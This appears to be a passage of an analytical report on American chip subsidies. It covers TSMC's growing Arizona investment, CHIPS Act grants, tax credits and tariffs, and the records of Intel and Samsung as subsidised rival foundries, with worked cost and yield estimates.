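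TSMC now has a similar dispute involving Intel. Lo Wei-jen, who joined TSMC in 2004 and became a senior vice president, retired on 27 July 2025 and went to Intel almost immediately, according to *TSMC sues ex-SVP for allegedly taking secrets to Intel* (Chen, 2025). TSMC sued him that November, relying on a non-compete agreement and claiming "a high likelihood" that he had leaked trade secrets, Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Sues Ex-Executive Over Move to Join Intel* (2025) reported. TSMC alleges that he looked at confidential information on its 2nm and A14 processes before retiring, according to TechNode's *TSMC ex-executive accused of leaking trade secrets after joining Intel* (2025). Intel denies the accusations, and its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told staff he saw no merit in them.

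The latest reports, from July 2026, mention no judgment in the lawsuit and no criminal charges. *Taiwan Erases TSMC Executive From ITRI Website After He Joined Intel* (Zafar, 2026) reported that prosecutors ordered searches of Lo's homes for computers and USB drives, and that the authorities asked to seize his shares and property. Lo had spent 18 years at Intel before he joined TSMC, so he may first have carried know-how from Intel to TSMC.

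Other engineers have reason to be careful. In July 2026 Taiwan's Supreme Court finalized the sentences of two former TSMC employees in another trade secret case (Focus Taiwan, *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*, 2026). Ten days earlier, prosecutors had announced charges against a former manager (Focus Taiwan, *Ex-TSMC manager indicted over alleged bid to leak secrets to China*, 2026). A subsidy can help an American rival offer TSMC's engineers higher pay, but the rival can't remove the risk of prosecution in Taiwan.

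### Suppliers that move with the fab

Some of the know-how belongs to other companies, such as those that purify chemicals, clean machine parts and maintain pumps. A fab can't easily replace these companies. According to WikiChip, under Copy Exactly, Intel "locks in" a supplier's part after approving it, and yearly audits check that nobody has modified the part. An American company with a cheaper product would have to persuade a fab to risk its yield on a trial. Wu and Liu's import data suggest that TSMC kept buying from its Taiwanese suppliers after it came to Arizona, and the difficulty of switching helps explain why.

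*Arizona lures chip boom with three key advantages* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that these suppliers were speeding up their move to the state as TSMC's planned investment grew. Small companies find it harder to afford such a move. In October 2026, Taiwan was raising at least $4 billion through an electronics industry association for an industrial park in Texas, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan raising $4 billion to build industrial park in Texas*. The park is for the many small manufacturers that TSMC and the electronics maker Foxconn depend on. Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said American companies and local workers could join too.

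Texas is far from TSMC's fabs in Phoenix, but it has Samsung's main American sites. A supplier that came to serve TSMC could also sell to Samsung, so suppliers may be the easiest way for manufacturing knowledge to reach a rival. TSMC can limit this, because a small supplier that depends on it for most of its sales won't want to share TSMC's specifications.

A fab for older chips can also help develop the suppliers and workers that a leading-edge fab needs. TSMC and its partners finished one in Kumamoto, Japan, in 2024, and TSMC is building a leading-edge fab beside it. The Congressional Research Service suggests that good relations with suppliers at the first fab may have influenced the plan for the second, and notes that local authorities and colleges set up training for both fabs. In Arizona, TSMC started with a leading-edge fab and had to build up suppliers, installers and engineers at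 the same time.

### Training programmes and the forecast shortage

The CHIPS Act awards include $296 million for training, just under 1% of the total in grants, shared among thirteen companies. TSMC, Intel and Micron get $65 million each, Samsung gets $45 million, and the other nine get $56 million between them. These are GAO's figures; the Congressional Research Service gives a total of $293 million and about $50 million for Intel. The money is for training engineers, technicians and construction workers, and some of it goes to schools and colleges. By July 2025 companies had sent Commerce 11 requests for payment. GAO's audit doesn't count the people trained, but GAO plans to cover the workforce in a later report.

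The awards look small next to the worker shortage the industry forecasts. In 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association projected that 67,000 of the new chip jobs created by 2030, or 58%, would go unfilled. The awards come to about $4,400 for each unfilled job.

The forecast is a weak guide to what fabs need, though. It assumes that Americans will keep earning technical degrees at the 2023 rate, although higher pay could attract more of them. It also includes chip design jobs. The association lobbies for companies that benefit from public training money. The expected hiring was not yet happening in early 2025, when national chip employment was back near its 2021 level. If there is a shortage, training may not fix it for chipmakers, because graduates could easily take jobs elsewhere. The same forecast projects a shortage of 1.4 million engineers, technicians and computer scientists in the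 wider economy.

The money is more significant for a single company. If it costs $150,000 in pay, travel and housing to send an engineer to Taiwan for 15 months, TSMC's $65 million would pay for about 430 people. But TSMC sent its American engineers well before its award became final in November 2024, so it was evidently willing to pay for the training itself. Companies have less reason to teach skills that any employer can use, such as installing pipes for ultrapure gases, because the worker may leave for a competitor. Public money is more likely to increase training in these skills. New York, for example, has invested $200 million in a network of centres that train people for advanced manufacturing.

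Arizona can also attract workers from elsewhere. *TSMC expansion strengthens Arizona's talent pull as advanced manufacturing shifts west* (Lee, 2026) gives a local estimate that around 100,000 people a year are moving to the state, but few of them can have worked in a fab.

### What money can buy, and how fast

Money can bring in installers and technicians within a year or two, if visas and unions allow it. GlobalFoundries needed about as long to bring in an existing process under licence. TSMC took about three and a half years from breaking ground in Phoenix to reporting yields as good as Taiwan's, even though it already had the process and the people who ran it. Later fabs on the same site may be quicker. TSMC's second one was due to start receiving equipment in the last quarter of 2026, and the company aims for volume production of 3nm chips in the second half of 2027, according to GeekRadar's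 *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

The ability to develop one competitive node after another takes longest to build, and nothing in these cases suggests that a government can buy it directly. Wei's estimate of five to seven years for a new node applies to a company that already has this ability. A subsidy can keep a rival's engineers employed while they try to develop it, but they also need large orders to learn from.

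Grants to TSMC could still help a rival in the long run. Intel has fabs in the same county as TSMC's Phoenix fabs, so an American engineer who learned to raise yields in Tainan could later join Intel without relocating, though trade secret law would limit what they could use there. But TSMC develops its new nodes in Taiwan, so people who have worked only in Phoenix will know much more about running a process than about developing the next one.

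## TSMC's expansion in Arizona

TSMC's plans for Phoenix have grown from one fab to a dozen plants in six years. Its CHIPS Act grant has stayed at $6.6 billion since 2024, so other factors must explain most of the growth since then.

### From $12 billion to $265 billion

In May 2020 TSMC announced that it would spend $12 billion over nine years on one fab with a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month. It added a second fab in December 2022, which brought the total to $40 billion. In April 2024, when it reached a preliminary agreement with the Commerce Department on the grant, it added a third, which brought the total to about $65 billion. A pledge of $100 billion in March 2025 raised the total to $165 billion, according to Capacity (2026). Fortune (2026) counts six fabs in that plan. TSMC also promised two packaging plants and a research centre. In July 2026 it added another $100 billion.

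The still higher figure of $365 billion comes from the White House. At the groundbreaking for the fifth fab on 4 December, Wei said TSMC was investing an additional $100 billion, and President Trump added that to the existing $265 billion. TSMC then explained that Wei had meant the $100 billion from July, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026), but a White House official still repeated the higher total. *川普喊3650億 台積電：仍2650億* (黃, 2026) describes Commerce Secretary Lutnick citing $265 billion twice on stage until Trump leaned over and whispered "365". The White House used $365 billion again in a release the next day, according to EconoTimes' *Trump breaks ground on TSMC chipmaking expansion in Arizona* (2026). TSMC's own total of $265 billion is the better figure to use because TSMC is making the investment.

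| Date | Announced total | $6.6 billion grant as a share |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $12 billion | No grant yet |
| December 2022 | $40 billion | No grant yet |
| April 2024 | $65 billion | 10% |
| March 2025 | $165 billion | 4% |
| July 2026 | $265 billion | 2.5% |
| December 2026 (White House only) | $365 billion | 1.8% |

TSMC announced its $165 billion total three months before Lutnick named 4% as the upper limit for awards, so he may have based the limit on TSMC's pledge.

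### One fab in production

TSMC has not yet spent most of the $265 billion it has promised. Wu and Liu found that by the end of 2025, TSMC and Intel had together invested less than a quarter of what they had pledged for Phoenix. On its July call, TSMC broke down its 2026 capital budget by type of technology but gave no figure for Arizona. If Arizona got a third of that budget each year, or about $21 billion, spending the $265 billion would take almost 13 years.

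GeekRadar gives the processes and production dates for several of the plants, and Chen the dates for moving in equipment:

| Plant | Process | State | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fab 1 | 4nm | Running | Since late 2024 |
| Fab 2 | 3nm | Building finished in 2025; equipment due from the last quarter of 2026 | Second half of 2027 |
| Fab 3 | 2nm and A16 | Under construction; equipment due in September 2027 | By the end of the decade |
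| Fab 4 | 2nm or newer | Site preparation under way in July 2026 | No date |
| Fab 5 | 2nm or newer | Groundbreaking on 4 December 2026 | No date |
| First packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Early construction work began in 2026 | No date |
| Fab 6, second packaging plant, at least four more plants | 2nm or newer, and packaging | Planned | No date |

A16 is a further development of 2nm, and A14 is the next full generation. Wei said the July money would probably pay for "four or more" plants, and agreed with an analyst that this included packaging. Both the $65 billion plan for three fabs and the $265 billion plan for twelve plants average about $22 billion per plant, so the total has grown mainly because TSMC plans more plants. But the larger plan includes packaging plants, which cost less than fabs, so the price of a fab has probably risen too.

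A fab may not supply chips until years after its building is finished. At the second fab, TSMC will need about two years after construction to install the equipment and get it working, and customers also have to check that their designs work on the new line. AMD has validated its fifth-generation server processors in Phoenix and plans to make the sixth generation there on 2nm. It already sells the sixth generation, but TSMC expects its first Arizona fab for 2nm chips to reach volume production only by the end of the decade, so the Arizona-made version could arrive years after the original.

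### Why the plans grew

TSMC got no larger grant when it raised its planned investment from $65 billion to $265 billion, and it had little need for one. In the second quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $40.2 billion and an operating margin of 60.3%, so its operating profit equaled the whole grant about every 25 days. The larger pledges may have helped to protect the grant, since TSMC made the March 2025 pledge just as Trump was telling Congress to scrap the CHIPS Act.

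The tax credit is a more likely explanation because it grows with spending. If the whole additional $200 billion qualified at 35%, TSMC would receive $70 billion. But the higher rate became law in July 2025, four months after the pledge that took the total to $165 billion. TSMC may have timed the fifth fab partly to meet the credit's year-end deadline for starting construction. But the credit can't explain why TSMC has promised plants it won't start by then, unless the company expects Congress to extend it.

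Trump prefers to credit tariffs for the expansion. The Congressional Research Service notes that in the March 2025 speech against the Act, he called them a better incentive than grants. If a wafer cost $20,000 from Taiwan and $24,000 from Arizona, a 25% tariff would raise the price of the Taiwanese wafer to $25,000, making the Arizona wafer cheaper. The threat of such a tariff can have much the same effect on a company deciding where to build a fab that will run for decades.

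This threat led to a deal between the United States and Taiwan in January 2026. Under the terms Commerce published then, Taiwanese companies are to invest at least $250 billion in the United States, and those that build fabs there get an exemption from chip tariffs. While a fab is under construction, its owner can import up to 2.5 times the planned capacity duty-free, and after completion 1.5 times the new capacity. A company planning a fab for 20,000 wafers a month could therefore import 50,000 a month from Taiwan during construction. With a 25% tariff on a $20,000 wafer, the exemption would save the company up to $3 billion a year, exceeding TSMC's entire grant in little more than two years. The saving was hypothetical at first, because the chip tariff Trump imposed that month was narrow and spared chips for American data centres, so the exemption mainly offered protection from a possible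 broader tariff.

Such an exemption rewards large plans, so it could well have encouraged the July 2026 pledge. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) presents that pledge as a result of the January deal. Trump also seems to have known about it in advance. He said on 1 July that TSMC was going to double its Arizona operations, about two weeks before the company confirmed any increase (Focus Taiwan, 2026). When Wei announced the investment, he thanked federal, state and city governments for their support but gave customer demand as the reason for it.

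The exemption for companies that build in the United States also affects competition. Without it, a tariff on foreign chips would have given Intel, which has most of its fabs in the United States, an advantage over TSMC. The exemption removes much of that advantage and gives TSMC another reason to expand in Intel's home market.

Demand for AI chips is the best explanation for the size of the expansion. TSMC expects its revenue to grow by slightly more than 40% in 2026 and has raised its capital budget for the year from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. In October 2025, well before the July announcement, Wei said the company was preparing to bring 2nm and newer processes to Arizona faster because of AI demand, AZ Big Media reported.

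But demand doesn't explain why TSMC is building in Arizona. TSMC is also building 13 plants in Taiwan, and its three additional 3nm fabs are in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan. American customers could in principle buy all their chips from Taiwan, as they did until 2024. Without the tariffs, the tax credit and customers' worries about depending on one island, TSMC would probably have built much of the same capacity in Taiwan, where it has its engineers and suppliers.

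Rivalry with Intel and Samsung may also have encouraged TSMC to expand in Arizona. Incumbents sometimes build capacity early to leave challengers fewer customers to win. If TSMC is doing this, American support for Intel and Samsung has indirectly given buyers more capacity from TSMC, even if neither rival wins their orders.

The July call offers only weak support for this explanation. Sunny Lin, an analyst at UBS, suggested that the extra $100 billion was important for TSMC to "secure the business in the US". Wei replied that the trend in demand was strong, and Wendell Huang, the finance chief, told her that the company invests where it sees business opportunities. Another analyst then asked about competition from Samsung, which has large profits from memory chips, and from Intel, which has political support. These exchanges show that investors were thinking about rivals, but a company has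 little reason to tell investors that it is building fabs to keep a competitor out.

TSMC is short of capacity. Huang reported that its fabs were fuller in the second quarter than in the first, and Wei said that the company was converting 5nm equipment to 3nm and looking for extra output wherever it could. A company that builds mainly to deter rivals would tend to have spare capacity, so demand is enough to explain the expansion for now. This could change if AI spending slows and TSMC keeps building.

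### How much the subsidies added

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab more than two years before the CHIPS Act passed and started building it in 2021. Even so, the grant for that fab may not have been a pure windfall. TSMC's original announcement mentioned a commitment of support from the federal government and Arizona, so the company may have gone ahead expecting a subsidy of unknown size.

The second fab offers better evidence about timing. In December 2022 TSMC planned to start production there in 2026, but in January 2024 it announced a delay, which it blamed partly on uncertainty about its award. After the award was settled, TSMC finished the building and moved production up to the second half of 2027, citing "strong demand from our customers" in remarks quoted by SemiWiki. The uncertainty probably caused only part of the delay, because TSMC was also short of skilled installers at the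 time. If it caused the whole delay, a quicker decision by Commerce might have brought 3nm production to Arizona about a year earlier.

The third fab is the investment most likely to have resulted from the grant, because TSMC added it in the same month that it reached its preliminary agreement with the Commerce Department. But a company negotiating a grant can also hold back a project it has already decided on and offer it as a concession.

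The cost to taxpayers of each additional dollar of investment depends on which of these accounts is right. The grant and a 35% tax credit on $65 billion of investment come to at most $29 billion. If TSMC would have built nothing without that aid, taxpayers paid up to 45 cents per additional dollar. If it would have built the first two fabs anyway, the aid added only the $25 billion third fab, and taxpayers paid up to $1.17 per additional dollar.

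For the $200 billion that TSMC has pledged since, the only direct subsidy in this calculation is the tax credit:

cost per additional dollar = 0.35 ÷ (share of the investment that the credit caused)

Each additional dollar of investment costs the government 70 cents if the credit caused half of the investment, and $1.75 if it caused a fifth. The lower share seems more plausible because demand is strong and TSMC has many other reasons to build in the United States, but no study has yet estimated the share.

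A one-time grant doesn't remove the continuing cost of operating abroad. Huang expects new overseas fabs to reduce TSMC's gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and by 3 to 4 points later. At TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, 2 to 3 points amount to $3.2–4.8 billion a year. The grant would cover at most about two years of that cost, some of which comes from fabs in Japan and Germany. TSMC can afford this because its gross margin is 67.7%. A rival that is barely breaking even would need higher prices or more aid.

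### What Arizona still takes from Taiwan

Wei calls the future Phoenix site an "independent" cluster, and it will have a research centre. But TSMC develops its new processes in Taiwan and runs them there first. It began volume production of 3nm in Taiwan at the end of 2022 and will start in Arizona almost five years later. For 2nm, which entered volume production in Taiwan in late 2025, the gap could be about four years. TSMC also plans to bring A14 to Arizona but has set no date for that, only 2028 for the process in general. Some expansions of existing processes also come to Taiwan first. According to Focus Taiwan, new 3nm lines in southern Taiwan are due to start in the first half of 2027, before Phoenix.

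The Taiwanese government's working rule also required TSMC's overseas fabs to stay at least one generation behind those in Taiwan, and in late 2025 officials discussed widening the gap to two. TSMC's published plans for Arizona would satisfy a one-generation rule. They would satisfy a two-generation rule only if officials count improved versions of a process, such as A16, as separate generations. Otherwise 3nm would be too new for Arizona in 2027, because Taiwan's most advanced full generation will still be 2nm. Under either rule, TSMC could not bring A14 to Arizona until its successor was running in Taiwan.

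As long as such a rule exists, American subsidies cannot bring the first production run of a new TSMC process to the United States. A government that wants the newest chips made at home first would need a company that develops them there, which is an argument for supporting Intel even if TSMC makes everything else more cheaply.

Packaging is the most urgent gap. In mid-2026, AI dies made in Phoenix still had to go to Taiwan to be packaged. TSMC hasn't said when its own packaging plant in Arizona will open or which chips it will handle, though Amkor's plant may help sooner. The fab also depends on Taiwanese suppliers for some chemicals and parts, but most of its machines come from Dutch, American and Japanese companies that could keep servicing them.

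### If Taiwan were cut off

If TSMC's first Arizona fab makes the 20,000 wafers a month that the company planned in 2020, and each sells for $20,000, the fab would bring in roughly $1.2 billion a quarter. That is 3% of TSMC's revenue and about 9% of its revenue from the 5nm family of processes, which includes 4nm. If the second fab is the same size, it would add about a tenth of today's 3nm revenue. Wei told analysts in 2025 that about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2nm and beyond would be in Arizona once the $165 billion plan was complete.

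| Time of the cut-off | Processes running in Arizona | Rough share of TSMC's output | Main thing missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 4nm | 9% of the 5nm family, no 3nm or 2nm | Advanced packaging |
| 2028 | 4nm and 3nm | About a tenth of each at today's volumes | Packaging, unless the new plants are ready |
| After completion of the $165 billion plan | 4nm to 2nm and beyond | About 30% of 2nm and newer | Development of the next process |

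These shares are upper limits for the first months of a crisis because they are based on the fabs running normally. How long production lasted would depend on stocks of Taiwanese materials and on how quickly engineers could approve substitutes without lowering the yield.

The United States could also get more AI chips from the same fab by making fewer other chips there. Apple is getting more than 100 million chips from Phoenix in 2026. If these average 1 square centimetre and 90% of them work, they take up about 14,500 of the fab's 20,000 wafers a month. Many of Apple's chips are smaller, so the true number of wafers may be well below that. If the fab made only Blackwell dies, it could supply enough for 288,000 processors a month, as in the earlier yield example. At the end of 2026, though, most of those dies would have to wait for packaging, and much of the memory would still have to come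 from Asia.

The shortage would get worse with time. TSMC's capital investment was $15.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, about 13 times what the first Arizona fab brings in by this estimate. If it were cut off from Taiwan, the Arizona business could keep making chips with its existing processes, but it could not pay for the next process or the people to develop it.

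## Intel and Samsung as subsidised rivals

Unlike more TSMC fabs in Arizona, Intel and Samsung could give buyers an independent source of the next node. Both develop their own leading-edge processes, and both won CHIPS Act awards to build fabs in the United States. Their record since then is the most direct evidence on whether a subsidy can produce a second supplier.

| | Intel | Samsung |
|---|---|---|
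| Award | $7.9 billion in grants and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, most of it later exchanged for shares | $4.7 billion in grants |
| Planned American investment | Nearly $90 billion in four states | $37 billion in Texas |
| Main delay | Ohio fab, from 2026 to 2030 | Taylor fab, first planned for 2024 |
| Newest process | 18A in volume production; 14A due in 2028 | 2nm |
| Reported yield on that process | 70% or 85% | 50–60% |
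| Foundry losses | About $30 billion since the start of 2024 | Not published separately |
| Main outside contract | Unnamed customer for 18A-P, November 2026 | Tesla, $16.5 billion to the end of 2033 |

### Intel's fab in Ohio

Intel won its final award in November 2024, just after losing $16.6 billion in one quarter (Verdict, 2025). Three months later it delayed the opening of its planned fab in New Albany, Ohio, from 2026 to 2030. According to the Congressional Research Service, Intel attributed the delay to the "needs of our business and broader market demand". In July 2025 it told local media that it might cancel the project if it couldn't find more customers. Intel was still building the fab in June 2026, although some websites list it as already producing chips.

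Intel already had its award, unlike TSMC when it delayed its second Arizona fab, but it lacked orders, which a construction grant does little to fix. If a company spreads the cost of a $20 billion fab over eight years and makes 240,000 wafers a year at full capacity, the building and machines add about $10,400 to the cost of each wafer. At a quarter of capacity, they add about $41,700. Grants and tax credits that pay for half the fab reduce that to about $20,800, still twice the figure for a full fab with no subsidy.

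In the second quarter of 2025, Intel concluded that it had more manufacturing equipment than it needed and took charges of $797 million. A year later, Intel (2026) reported in its quarterly filing that demand had exceeded supply throughout the first half of 2026, partly because its factories were full. *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) describes how Intel cancelled fabs in three countries and then ran out of capacity. If Intel's Ohio fab had opened in 2026, it might have been useful, though mainly for making Intel's own server processors.

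### How the government became a shareholder

In August 2025 the Trump administration exchanged the unpaid part of Intel's awards for shares. The government agreed to release $5.7 billion from the factory award "as promptly as practicable" and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave as Intel carries out that programme, a total of $8.9 billion. In return it received 9.9% of the company, about 433 million shares at $20.47 each, which would make it the largest shareholder. Intel had evidently already collected the other $2.2 billion of its factory award.

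The deal therefore added no public money beyond what Commerce had already promised. Intel got the money sooner and no longer has to meet the project milestones in its original contract, so Commerce can no longer withhold payments if the Ohio project is delayed again. Intel's other shareholders gave up a tenth of the company for money that Intel could otherwise have earned as a grant.

What the government gained, apart from the shares, was a penalty if Intel gives up control of its factories. It holds warrants to buy up to 241 million more shares at $20 each, which it can use only if Intel's stake in its foundry business falls below 51%. The penalty depends on the share price:

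cost to other shareholders = 241 million × (share price − $20)

If exercised at a share price of $25, roughly the price when Intel signed the deal, the warrants would be worth $1.2 billion. At $100, they would be worth $19 billion. Intel's finance chief said the arrangement was meant to deter a sale of the foundry business, and the rise in the share price has made it a much stronger deterrent. But Intel can still sell up to 49% of the business, and the warrants don't require it to develop another node or find an outside customer. They also expire after five years, in 2030.

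The rising share price has also made Intel's accounts hard to interpret. Europa Press' *Intel se desploma hasta un 30% tras perder 11.441 millones de dólares* (2026) reported a net loss of $11.4 billion for the first nine months of 2026, most of it from the deal with the government. Intel still owes the government 143 million shares, now in escrow, at a fixed price, and must record a larger liability when its share price rises. This produced a non-cash loss of $13.6 billion in the first half of the year. In June Intel valued the obligation at $15.6 billion, or about $109 a share, more than five times what the government is paying. Taxpayers had made a large paper gain by then, although the shares later fell by as much as 30% on 30 October, the day after the third-quarter results.

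Intel warned investors that the courts, Congress or a later administration could void the arrangement. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who fear "inefficiency, politicization, and favoritism". The arrangement is a particular problem for anyone who wants several suppliers, because the government now profits when Intel takes an order from Samsung.

### What Intel's 18A process can do

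Intel's 18A process competes with TSMC's 2nm process. Intel began selling products made on 18A in high volume at the start of 2026, first for laptops and later for servers, which shows that it can manufacture on a leading-edge node. 18A-P, an improved version for both Intel and outside customers, entered risk production in June, the stage at which a foundry makes small batches to prove that a process works.

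Estimates of 18A's yield differ. In *Intel Posts Results, Losses Mount For Foundry Unit*, LaPedus (2026) quotes John Vinh, a KeyBanc analyst, who estimated in July that the yield had risen from 65% to 85% in a quarter. Vinh put the yield of TSMC's 2nm process at 90% and Samsung's at 50–60%. In November Lip-Bu Tan, Intel's chief executive, said that 18A yield was "now at 70%". Rojas (2026) noted in *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* that Tan didn't say which measure of yield he meant.

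Both figures could be right for different chips. In the textbook formula, a chip with twice the area has the square of the original yield. The table uses this to work out what each reported figure would mean for an AI die of 8 square centimetres, depending on the size of the chip behind the report:

| Process and reported yield | AI die yield if the reported chip was 1 cm² | AI die yield if the reported chip was 4 cm² |
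|---|---|---|
| Intel 18A, 70% (Tan) | 6% | 49% |
| Intel 18A, 85% (Vinh) | 27% | 72% |
| TSMC 2nm, 90% (Vinh) | 43% | 81% |
| Samsung 2nm, 50–60% (Vinh) | 0.4–2% | 25–36% |

Spare circuits would improve all of these figures. Still, Tan's 70% could mean a process that is nearly useless for large AI dies or one that many buyers would accept. Intel's first 18A products use fairly small dies, so the worse case is a real possibility. A designer can also avoid the problem by splitting a large processor into several small dies and joining them in the package, so a foundry with mediocre yield has good reason to look for customers who do that.

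Intel has cut its 18A costs by 40%, according to *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* (Hsiao, 2026). The drop probably reflects both better yield and higher volume. But in the second quarter, 18A wafers were still expensive enough to offset most of the gain from Intel's higher foundry sales and cheaper wafers on older processes.

### Orders, trials, packaging deals and shareholdings

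News reports often count any company that deals with Intel's foundry as a customer. A chip designer can try a process by ordering test chips, which commits it to very little. Adapting a complete processor to the process is a much bigger step, since the engineering can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but the designer can still cancel before production. A volume order commits it to buying wafers. Packaging deals and share purchases involve no wafers from Intel's fabs.

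On 18 November 2026 Tan told a conference in Austin that Intel had "just signed the first customer" for 18A. Intel's technology chief later said the customer would use 18A-P. Intel has not published the customer's name or the contract's volume or value. Stan (2026), in *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer*, points out that Socionext, a Japanese chip designer, had said in August that it would develop chips on 18A-P, and that Intel did not explain how the new deal differs.

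Tan's word "first" also casts doubt on older announcements. In February 2024 Microsoft said it planned to have a chip made on 18A. If the November 2026 customer really is the first, Microsoft's plan had not become a production contract in more than two and a half years.

On the day of Tan's remarks, Microsoft and Intel announced a different sort of deal, under which Microsoft will buy Intel's Xeon server processors for several years and use Intel's EMIB packaging for its own Azure chips. EMIB connects the dies in a package with small silicon bridges. LaPedus reports that Amazon and Google have also chosen a version of it. Intel can therefore offer an alternative to TSMC's CoWoS packaging, which would relieve a bottleneck, but the dies inside the package can still come from TSMC. Vinh put the packaging's yield at 98% but said that Intel was short of substrates, the boards on which the dies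 sit, because only 60–70% of them work.

| Company | What it has agreed to | Kind of deal |
|---|---|---|
| Altera | Wafers worth $181 million in the second quarter of 2026 | Volume purchases by a former subsidiary |
| Unnamed customer | 18A-P, signed by November 2026 | Contract of unknown size |
| Socionext | Developing chips on 18A-P | Design commitment |
| Tesla | 14A, for its Terafab chip project | Commitment to a process due in 2028 |
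| Apple | Reported plans for laptop and tablet processors | Unconfirmed by either company |
| Microsoft | EMIB packaging and Xeon processors | Packaging deal and product purchase |
| Amazon and Google | EMIB packaging | Reported packaging deals |
| Nvidia | $5 billion of shares and joint products | Equity purchase and product partnership |
| SoftBank | $2 billion of shares | Equity purchase |

*Intel returns to profit as cost cuts and new backers lift Q3* (Particle News) reports that SoftBank and Nvidia invested in Intel in 2025. Nvidia also agreed that Intel would make products that work with Nvidia's AI systems. The deal gives Intel's factories more work and gives Nvidia a reason to want them to survive, but it doesn't include an order for Nvidia's own AI processors. Vinh believes that Intel has won designs from Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and others, but LaPedus cautions that these may be for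 packaging.

According to Intel's filing, its foundry took in $293 million from outside customers in the second quarter of 2026, up from $22 million a year earlier. Most of the growth came from reclassifying an existing buyer, the programmable-chip maker Altera, which accounted for $181 million. Intel owned all of Altera until September 2025 and still owns 49%. All other outside customers together paid $112 million for wafers, packaging and testing. That is 2% of the foundry's revenue and roughly what TSMC takes in every six hours.

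These figures show how little outside business Intel had when it signed the recent deals, but they don't prove that the deals are small, because revenue lags behind contracts by years. A large prepayment for wafers would be better evidence than another announcement. Intel already takes prepayments, and by June 2026 customers had paid it $1.2 billion in long-term deposits to secure future supplies of products.

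### The future of 14A

In July 2025, a month before its deal with the government, Intel warned that it might pause or abandon 14A, the node after 18A, if it could not win a significant outside customer. Doing so would have left only TSMC, Samsung and the start-up Rapidus developing new leading-edge processes for sale outside China.

Intel's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter of 2026 still listed this risk, in a slightly softer form that also counted demand from Intel's own products. In the second quarter, Intel committed to finishing the 14A process, with mass production in 2028 (Shilov, 2026). According to Webull, Tesla had recently signed up for 14A, but in its filing Intel mentions only "potential significant customers" evaluating the process. It also says that committed demand will determine how much capacity it builds, so it has not promised a large fab for 14A.

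Intel's foundry has made an operating loss in every quarter since the company began to report it separately in 2024. LaPedus puts the total at $28 billion by mid-2026, and the third quarter added $1.9 billion. At the average of about $2.7 billion a quarter, the government's $8.9 billion would cover less than ten months of losses. The losses are shrinking, from $3.2 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $2.1 billion a year later.

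The size of the Intel foundry's loss depends partly on what it charges Intel's own product divisions, its main customer. These prices are meant to resemble market prices. If the foundry had charged 10% more in the second quarter, its loss would have been about $550 million smaller, and the product divisions' profit would have been smaller by the same amount.

Those divisions keep the foundry going, with an operating profit of $4.8 billion that quarter. Sales of data-centre processors rose 59% on the year, as AI developers bought more of the ordinary processors that run alongside AI chips. Growth reached 78% in the third quarter, according to Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026). Brookfield, a private investor that owns 49% of Intel's two new fabs in Arizona, also put in $4.1 billion in the first half of 2026. In June Intel had about $8.8 billion in tax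 receivables, mostly from the Section 48D credit, which Intel receives without giving up shares.

Intel raised its capital budget for 2026 to $20 billion, a third of TSMC's. Intel (2026) reported $8.1 billion in cash from operations for the first half of the year, roughly what it spent on plants and equipment. It also paid $14.2 billion, far more than its whole CHIPS Act grant, to buy back a 49% share in its Irish fab. Intel can therefore afford to develop one more node, but whether it can match TSMC's capacity on that node depends on orders.

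The boom in server processors means that outside customers may have to compete with Intel's own products for factory capacity. In October, Tan called increasing the supply of Xeons an immediate priority. A chip designer that books wafers at Intel has to trust Intel to deliver them even when it could earn more by using the same machines for its own chips.

### Samsung's fab in Texas

Samsung announced its fab in Taylor, Texas, in November 2021 and planned to begin production in 2024. In December 2023 it postponed full-scale production to 2025. The Congressional Research Service cites trade reports that Samsung was pressing the government to pay out CHIPS Act money faster, which suggests that the wait for its award contributed to the delay. Samsung later postponed the date to 2026.

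Samsung's preliminary award in April 2024 was for up to $6.4 billion. By the time the Commerce Department completed the deal that December, Samsung had reduced its plans, and the final grant was $4.7 billion for four projects in Taylor and Austin. In July 2025 Nikkei reported that Samsung was delaying completion of the Taylor fab because it had no customers for it, and that the 4nm process originally planned there no longer matched what customers wanted.

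In 2022, Samsung lost orders from some of the customers it needed. Nvidia had used Samsung's 8nm process for the gaming processors it launched in 2020, but went back to TSMC for the next generation. Qualcomm, which designs phone processors, switched a flagship chip from Samsung to TSMC. That same year, Samsung was the first to announce production with a new type of transistor, on its 3nm process, but the yield was reportedly poor. A lack of money did not cause these problems, since Samsung's memory business has financed far larger investments than any CHIPS Act grant.

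On 28 July 2025 Samsung disclosed a $16.5 billion contract running to the end of 2033. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company was the customer and that the Taylor fab would make Tesla's AI6 processor, which is meant for cars, robots and data centres. Unlike most of Intel's deals, this one has a named buyer, product, factory and value.

Samsung's $16.5 billion deal with Tesla is still modest by TSMC's standards, since TSMC takes in that much revenue in less than six weeks. Spread evenly, the deal is worth about $2 billion a year, which would buy about 8,000 wafers a month at $20,000 each. But it is three and a half times Samsung's grant, and it improved the prospects of a fab that the grant alone had not been enough to complete. Musk also said that Samsung had agreed to let Tesla help make the production line more efficient, so Tesla may supply some engineering as well as orders.

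In October 2025 Musk said that both Samsung and TSMC would make the preceding chip, AI5. That is closer to a true second source than anything Intel has announced. Samsung said the same month that it planned to start operating Taylor in 2026. But opening a fab is an early step, and Vinh's estimate of 50–60% for Samsung's 2nm yield in July 2026 suggests reaching an acceptable cost will take longer. Tesla has also signed up for Intel's 14A, so it doesn't seem to be relying on Samsung alone for later generations.

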